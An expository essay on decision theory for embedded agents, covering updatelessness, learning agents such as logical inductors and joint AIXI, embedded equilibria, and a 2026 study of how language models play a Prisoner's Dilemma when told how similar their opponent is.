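In an ordinary causal graph, everything downstream of an act is in the future, so the agent has observed none of it and has nothing to forget. In the logical graph, the agent can already have seen something downstream of its output. It therefore has to decide whether to keep that knowledge, as well as whether to cut the links leading into its output. This gives four options, shown with what each does in the hitchhiker case if the agent has made no commitment:

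| | Keep downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming links | Option 1: refuses | Option 2: pays |
| Keep incoming links | Option 3 (EDT): refuses | Option 4: pays |

Under options 1 and 3, the agent still knows that it is in the city, so paying is a pure loss. Under options 2 and 4, it forgets this and works out again whether the driver would have picked it up. If rescue is worth 1,000 and the payment costs 1, outputting "pay" is worth 999 and outputting "refuse" is worth 0.

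The post leaves open whether option 2 or option 4 is better. They lead to different choices in the version of XOR blackmail that uses a proof instead of a letter. Option 4 retains the incoming links and therefore the evidence they carry, so an agent using it burns the $10, while an agent using option 2 keeps the money.

Forgetting downstream facts doesn't make an agent fully updateless. In counterfactual mugging, the coin toss doesn't depend on the agent's choice, so under all four options the agent still knows that the coin landed tails. The post adds a separate rule that the agent should never update on observations. The stated reason is that both EDT and FDT credit one decision with the acts of many copies, which can count the same evidence twice.

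The standard example is *Sleeping Beauty*, where someone wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. If she counts possible wakings, she considers tails twice as likely as heads. If she also treats her choice as settling the bets at both wakings after tails, she doubles the weight of tails again and accepts odds of 4 to 1. The fair odds are 2 to 1, because a bet on tails wins twice for every time it loses. CDT avoids this problem because a causal agent counts only the effect of its current bet. An agent's view of what depends on its choice can therefore give it a reason to stop updating, even though dependence and updating are separate questions.

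### Which earlier viewpoint to choose from

An updateless agent compares policies from an earlier viewpoint. Demski argues that this rule is clear and optimal for single-player games with a known set of possible histories, but acknowledges that this doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about logic. *Coherent Care* adds that CDT and EDT can work from the agent's current beliefs, while the updateless rule also needs a *prior*, the probabilities from before any observation, which the decision problem doesn't supply.

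Alexei's prior could cover every game he might be playing, but Emmy has to think of new possibilities as she goes. Demski and Garrabrant point out that her earlier self therefore doesn't know enough to make all her decisions for her. It can't have chosen a response to something it had never thought of, and it may have assigned no probability to what turns out to be true.

Logical facts cause a further difficulty. Suppose that the predictor in counterfactual mugging checks whether some distant digit of pi is even instead of tossing a coin. Before calculating the digit, Emmy could have considered both answers equally likely and gladly accepted the bargain. She then calculates it and finds that the bargain requires her to pay. To pay, she must set aside a mathematical fact as well as an observation. Demski and Garrabrant call this *logical updatelessness* and list it as an open problem, because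 updateless decision theory assumes a Bayesian agent that already knows every logical truth. The version of FDT in *Operationalizing FDT* doesn't pay here unless logical updatelessness is added as an extra rule, because the digit isn't downstream of the agent's choice.

It is unclear how much mathematics Emmy should set aside. If she takes the digit into account, she refuses to pay. If she sets aside too much, she may not know enough arithmetic to work out what her policies would lead to. She would also be exposed to odd demands. Someone could ask her for $100 on the grounds that he would have given her $10,000 if 7 × 8 had been 54, and she might have agreed to that deal before she learned her multiplication tables.

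*Operationalizing FDT* suggests letting the agent update to some extent on its own reasoning but never on observations. As the post admits, this draws an arbitrary line between working something out internally and reading the answer from a calculator. Emmy might refuse to pay if she calculated the digit herself but pay if she saw it on a screen, even though she would learn the same fact either way. Demski's essay mentions an alternative in which the agent keeps its prior alongside its current beliefs and can revise the prior when it thinks of something new. Emmy could then consider possibilities she had missed earlier, but she would still need a rule for which discoveries should change the prior and which to set aside as observations.

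## What agents that learn about themselves come to do

An agent that faces similar choices many times can learn from experience what tends to follow each act, without being given a causal or logical graph. If all capable learners came to choose as one of the three views recommends, that would be some evidence for that view. But the choices a learner comes to make depend heavily on how well others can predict its experiments.

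### Experiments that a predictor can't foresee

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, turns the five-and-ten problem into a form of Newcomb's problem. The agent takes 5 or 10 and also receives a bonus that depends on p, the probability that a predictor gives to its taking the 5. Apart from a scaling factor,

payoff = amount taken + 100 × p

An agent that reliably takes the 5 gets 105 each round, and one that reliably takes the 10 gets 10. Taking the 5 therefore corresponds to one-boxing.

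The agent learns by logical induction and conditions on its acts, as an evidential agent does. It also explores, taking each amount at random with a small probability. The predictor uses the agent's own probabilities, so neither can tell when the agent is about to explore. If p is currently 0.9, the agent gets 95 for taking the 5 and 100 for taking the 10. The difference is the same at any value of p, so the agent learns that taking the 10 is worth 5 more. As it takes the 10 more often, p falls, and it ends up with little more than 10 a round.

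As with the would-be security guard, the agent has learned from random exploration only what its act causes, so it chooses as CDT recommends even though nobody programmed it to. Garrabrant expects the same agent to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. If they start by cooperating, the opponent doesn't match the agent's random defections, so the agent does better when it defects. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent gradually learns to expect it.

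If a much more powerful predictor can also foresee the random acts, the agent gets 105 whenever it takes the 5 and 10 whenever it takes the 10. The same learning rule then leads it to take the 5 instead.

*Predictable Exploration* gives two reasons why the alternative, making exploration predictable to everyone, fails. First, an agent that can predict its next act may again have poor estimates for the others. Second, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose cooperation others can foresee may invite them to defect, so it would probably learn to defect too.

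Nor does a powerful predictor teach the agent to be updateless. In a second problem of Garrabrant's, the agent knows a random bit that the predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent receives a bonus of 100 times the probability that the predictor gives to its taking the 5 when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1, which averages

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (10 + 100) = 57.5

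The learner takes the 10 whether the bit is 0 or 1, and averages about 10. When the bit is 0, taking the 5 only costs it money, and when the bit is 1, nothing it does can change how it would have acted if the bit had been 0. It therefore never learns from its rewards in rounds where the bit is 1 to take the 5 in rounds where the bit is 0.

### Self-knowledge can make CDT and EDT agree

Demski developed a more general argument in *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*. He complained that people often give the causal agent a causal graph and the evidential agent a set of probabilities without checking that the two describe the same problem. He therefore gave both agents the same graph. The agent chooses a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each act, and then acts at random with those probabilities. Demski made three further assumptions:

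1. Every act has at least some small probability.
2. The agent knows its mixed strategy when it evaluates its acts.
3. Nothing influences the act except the mixed strategy.

The proof is that once the agent knows its strategy, the act carries no further information about what led to that strategy. Conditioning on the act then gives the same result as intervening on it, so CDT and EDT allow the same strategies.

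Suppose, for example, that an agent knows it one-boxes with probability 0.95. The predictor also knows this but can't foresee the random draw, and it fills the opaque box with probability 0.95. The box is equally likely to be full whichever act the draw produces, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under both theories. The agent's strategy is therefore not optimal under either theory. The only stable strategy is to two-box as often as the rule on minimum probabilities permits.

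A predictor might also foresee the random draw. Demski's third assumption allows this only if the prediction is downstream of the act in the graph. A causal agent using that graph one-boxes, because it counts the prediction as an effect of its choice. An agent that learned its graph from experiments could well place the prediction there, since the prediction would match every act it tried. But a causal theorist who knows the prediction came first would say the graph is wrong.

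Demski described his theorem as a version of the tickle defence. Philosophers have objected that a theory of rationality should also guide agents that don't know themselves well. Demski doubted that advanced AI systems would face any fundamental barrier to self-knowledge. He concluded that we should look to updateless reasoning or bargaining for cooperation with a twin, rather than to a better kind of counterfactual.

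Demski soon became less confident because of XOR blackmail. Suppose that a homeowner receives many such letters over the years and decides at random whether to pay, and that the predictor foresees these decisions too. She will find that she has termites exactly when she refuses to pay. Her experiments would teach her that paying gets rid of termites, which is plainly false, because the pattern comes from the predictor's choice of when to write. Demski admitted that he didn't know where we get the notion of causation that gives the right answer, or whether to trust it.

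In *CDT EDT UDT*, he moved further from his earlier view after considering Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. The predictor simulates the agent looking at a full box and shows it one in reality only if the simulated agent takes that box alone. The real agent therefore never takes both boxes after seeing a full one, even when exploring. It learns to be almost certain that it will take only the full box when it sees one, even if its usual response would be to take both. It never observes the result of taking both, so its initial belief about that result can determine its policy.

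Demski pointed out that the agent could get the missing evidence by simulating its own response to a full box and noticing that no full box appears on days when this response is to take both. He hadn't managed to turn this idea into a learning algorithm, and in a later note on the post he withdrew his support for the post's general direction, though not for most of its observations.

The post also discussed the idea that uncertainty about being in a simulation could make CDT imitate updateless choice, if the agent counted its possible selves correctly. Wei Dai replied with the case of a driver who faces two junctions she can't tell apart. Leaving at the first pays 1, leaving at the second pays 0, and driving past both pays 2. She should obviously keep driving. But suppose she expects always to leave. She then infers that she is at the first junction, and that if she drove on, she would leave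 at the second and get 0. Leaving now is better by causal standards, so she leaves as she expected and keeps following the bad policy. Demski accepted the correction.

### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Garrabrant's learner estimates the value of every act, including those it rarely performs. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids having to specify what reward an untaken act would have brought. Its agent faces a sequence of decisions and considers many *hypotheses*, which are programs that each recommend an option and predict the reward for taking it. The agent also estimates its own reward in each round.

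It has to meet two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent may go on rejecting it only if it has tested the hypothesis and found that it falls short. A test consists of following the recommendation, and the hypothesis's record is

record = Σ (reward received − reward promised)

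where the sum runs over the tests. If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, the record must fall without limit.

One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction before each decision. Every hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it predicts, up to the amount it has. The agent does what the highest bidder recommends, and that bidder pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that overestimate rewards run out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance whose total grows without limit, so it can eventually afford another test. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

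The method handles a problem that a deterministic agent with perfect logical knowledge could not. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this situation, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that always knew the value of both options would know what it was about to choose, and would then prefer the other one. Oesterheld and colleagues show that their agent learns to take the 0.5 almost every time. The hypothesis that recommends this option predicts a reward of 0.5 and is always correct, so the agent has to earn at least that much on average.

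The same reasoning leads the agent to one-box in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor never errs, a hypothesis that recommends taking one box and predicts $1,000,000 is right whenever the agent tests it. A hypothesis that recommends taking both boxes and predicts $1,001,000 is always wrong when tested, because the predictor has foreseen the choice and left the opaque box empty.

This result holds only if the predictor can foresee the tests. In Garrabrant's first problem, the agent's hypotheses might be able to compute p before the choice. If so, the promise "take the 10 and receive 10 + 100p" always comes true, and the agent must take the 10 almost every time to earn that much. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose as EDT recommends. An evidential agent that already knew the prediction would also take the 10, so this case doesn't distinguish their agents from evidential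 ones.

Many theories of learning instead require low *regret*, the gap between what the learner earned and what some alternative would have earned. An agent that takes the sure 0.5 has high regret because the other option would have yielded 1 each time, even though a deterministic agent can't earn more than 0.5. Randomising can reduce regret if the environment can't foresee the result. Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible that rationality should require reducing regret in this way, since doing so can mean earning less. A causal theorist has more reason to care about regret, because regret compares acts while holding the environment's response fixed.

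When two of these agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, they can learn to cooperate, even though each considers only its reward in the current round, whereas learners that minimise regret end up defecting. But the theorem proves only that some pairs will cooperate. It allows almost any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself, so it can't be used to predict that two given agents will cooperate. The guarantees also apply only to long-run averages, not to any single choice.

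### A universal agent that predicts its own acts

AIXI, the standard dualistic agent, assigns probabilities to what it will observe but treats its actions as inputs from outside. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most direct way to change this. Its *joint AIXI* predicts a single sequence of alternating actions and observations, as though the same laws produced both.

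This makes the agent evidential. When it considers an act, it adjusts the weight of each hypothesis H by how strongly H predicted that act:

weight of H given the act ∝ prior weight of H × P(history and act | H)

Suppose that joint AIXI plays against a twin and gives equal weight to two hypotheses. On the first, programs like theirs cooperate with probability 0.9, and on the second with probability 0.1. If it considers cooperating, the first hypothesis rises to a weight of 0.9, and the chance that the twin cooperates becomes

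0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Suppose an agent puts its twin's chance of cooperating at 0.82 if it considers cooperating and 0.18 if it considers defecting. Let mutual cooperation give each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Cooperating is then worth 2.46 and defecting 1.72. An agent that didn't adjust the weights would put the twin's chance of cooperating at 0.5 in both cases, so it would value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3.

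An agent can predict its own acts without treating them as evidence about other agents. Self-AIXI, an earlier design, is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment, but it starts out assuming that the two are independent. It therefore learns about its own policy from its acts, but learns nothing from them about other agents.

Joint AIXI's weakness is that it isn't among its own hypotheses. The hypotheses are all computable, at least by successive approximation, but the agent's actions are harder to compute than that, so the usual proofs that a Bayesian learner comes to predict well don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about the agent's actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

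In the worst case, the agent fails to learn even a trivially simple environment, in which it outputs 0 or 1 each round and receives a reward equal to its output. For some sequences of acts, it never becomes lastingly confident that the next reward will equal the act, even though every earlier reward did. Ordinary AIXI learns this environment because it doesn't need to explain the acts.

Wyeth and Hutter offer a partial repair. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because under some hypotheses the sequence stops. *Normalisation* divides each probability by their total. With this change, the agent learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary chooses the agent's acts. Its lasting doubt in the trivial environment must therefore have been about whether anything would come next, not about which reward it would be. Wyeth and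 Hutter think the repair is unlikely to extend to environments with chance in them, but leave the question open.

The failure doesn't show that evidential reasoning is unsound, because no program could produce the adversary's sequence and joint AIXI might never choose such acts itself. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments when it chooses its own acts. They also mention a related model that scores each hypothesis only by how well it predicted the observations, given the acts. In their view, that model gives some weight to both CDT and EDT but updates those weights by causal standards.

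### Agents that expect others to resemble them

A better solution is to include the agent among its own hypotheses, which is possible with a *reflective oracle*. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about the likely output of a program, even one that can consult the oracle, and avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random. An agent with such an oracle can consider worlds that contain agents with the same oracle, including itself. An algorithm can approximate a suitable oracle increasingly well over time, though Wyeth and Hutter caution that the resulting agent is still a model of intelligence with unlimited computing power.

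*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build a theory of several agents that learn about each other. Each agent considers hypotheses about whole universes that include itself and the other agents. The theory requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent assigns the actual universe a positive probability. The agent's predictions then converge on the truth, even if the other agents are still learning. The theory also avoids the infinite regress in which one agent predicts another that is predicting it.

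Meulemans and colleagues chose EDT because they think an agent's own acts are evidence about agents that resemble it. AI systems may be alike because they are copies of one model, organisms because they share genes, and agents with different origins because they arrived at the same way of solving a problem. An agent that models all of them together will expect similar agents to behave similarly in similar situations. An agent following CDT would ignore this expectation when choosing.

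The universal version of the agent doesn't need to be told that other agents are similar to it. Like AIXI, it favours worlds with short descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that its beliefs always contain some link between its own policy and its environment.

They then define equilibria for such agents. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard equilibrium concept in game theory, no player can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs about the universe, including what it infers about the other agents from its own actions. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents respond to how similar they really are. Spohn had earlier proposed a related idea, dependency equilibria.

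Using the payoffs from the example with joint AIXI, suppose that two agents have come to cooperate, and that each believes the other would cooperate with probability x if it defected itself. Defecting is then worth

5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x

Cooperating is worth 3, so each agent keeps cooperating if x is below 0.5. Now suppose that both have come to defect, and that each believes the other would cooperate with probability y if it cooperated itself. Cooperating is then worth 3y and defecting is worth 1, so they keep defecting if y is below one third.

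The main convergence theorem shows that agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, but it doesn't show that they will cooperate. If both always cooperate, neither observes what happens when it defects, so experience doesn't correct x. Likewise, if both always defect, experience doesn't correct y. The agents can correctly predict everything that happens and still be wrong about the acts they don't perform, as in the five-and-ten problem. A preference for simple universes makes some link between the agents more plausible, but the link may still be too weak to support cooperation.

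Meulemans and colleagues argue that their results support EDT as a standard of rationality for embedded agents. Their strongest point is that an agent predicts others better if it accounts for its similarity to them. But a causal theorist can make the same predictions and still deny, as she does in Newcomb's problem, that she has reason to choose an act because it is evidence of a good outcome it doesn't cause. The mathematics shows how learning agents would behave under strong assumptions, one of which is that they choose as EDT recommends.

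### What language models do

Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their agents are a useful theoretical model of AI systems built on language models, which also predict acts and observations together. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine language models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when told how similar the other player is. They varied the reported similarity from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points and collected ten decisions from each model at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

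| Model | Choices as the reported similarity rises |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both acts at every level, cooperating slowly more often |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates at most 70% of the time, at 80% similarity, then falls back to 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switch sharply from defecting to cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Change over several levels from defecting to cooperating |
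| Qwen 3.5 27B | Goes from defecting at 0% to cooperating at 100% |

The six models in the last three rows all reached full cooperation by somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity. A language model that classified their written reasoning found that maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration throughout, while concern for the total payoff was mostly absent, which suggests that they weren't simply being kind. Arguments resembling superrationality became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, and defected even at 100% similarity.

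Several models interpreted the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and then had to assume what the other player would do otherwise. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0, and let s be the score. If the other player otherwise defects, as the models usually assumed, cooperating has an expected value of 2s and defecting 1, so a model should cooperate when s is above 0.5. If the other player otherwise does the opposite, defecting has an expected value of 3 − 2s, so s has to be above 0.75. Two models that both reason evidentially can therefore start cooperating at different scores.

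Kundu and colleagues also describe this behaviour using an equilibrium in which each player expects that if it changes strategy, the other will change with it, with a probability given by their similarity score. At a score of 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and at 1 the players choose as exact copies should. They present it as a description of how models behave, and say they are unlikely to settle whether an ideally rational agent would reason this way.

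Some of the cooperation is hard to defend even by evidential standards. The researchers told the models that the similarity score came from a particular test, such as moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire or a difficult exam. The instructions encouraged the models to consider the test's relevance, but the choice of test made little difference. In two conditions, the score came from random die rolls or coin tosses, so it was no evidence about the other player's choice. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised this, and when a random score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

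Models could also judge similarity poorly. When the similarity score measured how often two models gave the same answers on the difficult exam, it was low, and they almost always defected. When the models judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning on the same exam, they gave higher scores and cooperated much more. An evidential agent should cooperate only if the score is evidence of how the other player will choose, and these models often didn't check whether it was.

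More capable models may have more favourable attitudes towards EDT. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found this trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, after Oesterheld and others had first established it in 2025. If better reasoning causes the trend, the trend is slight evidence for EDT, much as agreement among careful philosophers would be. But more capable models may also have absorbed more of the writing in favour of one-boxing, or their developers may have trained them in ways that encourage cooperation. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and a causal theorist could accept any of them without changing her mind about what a rational agent should do.
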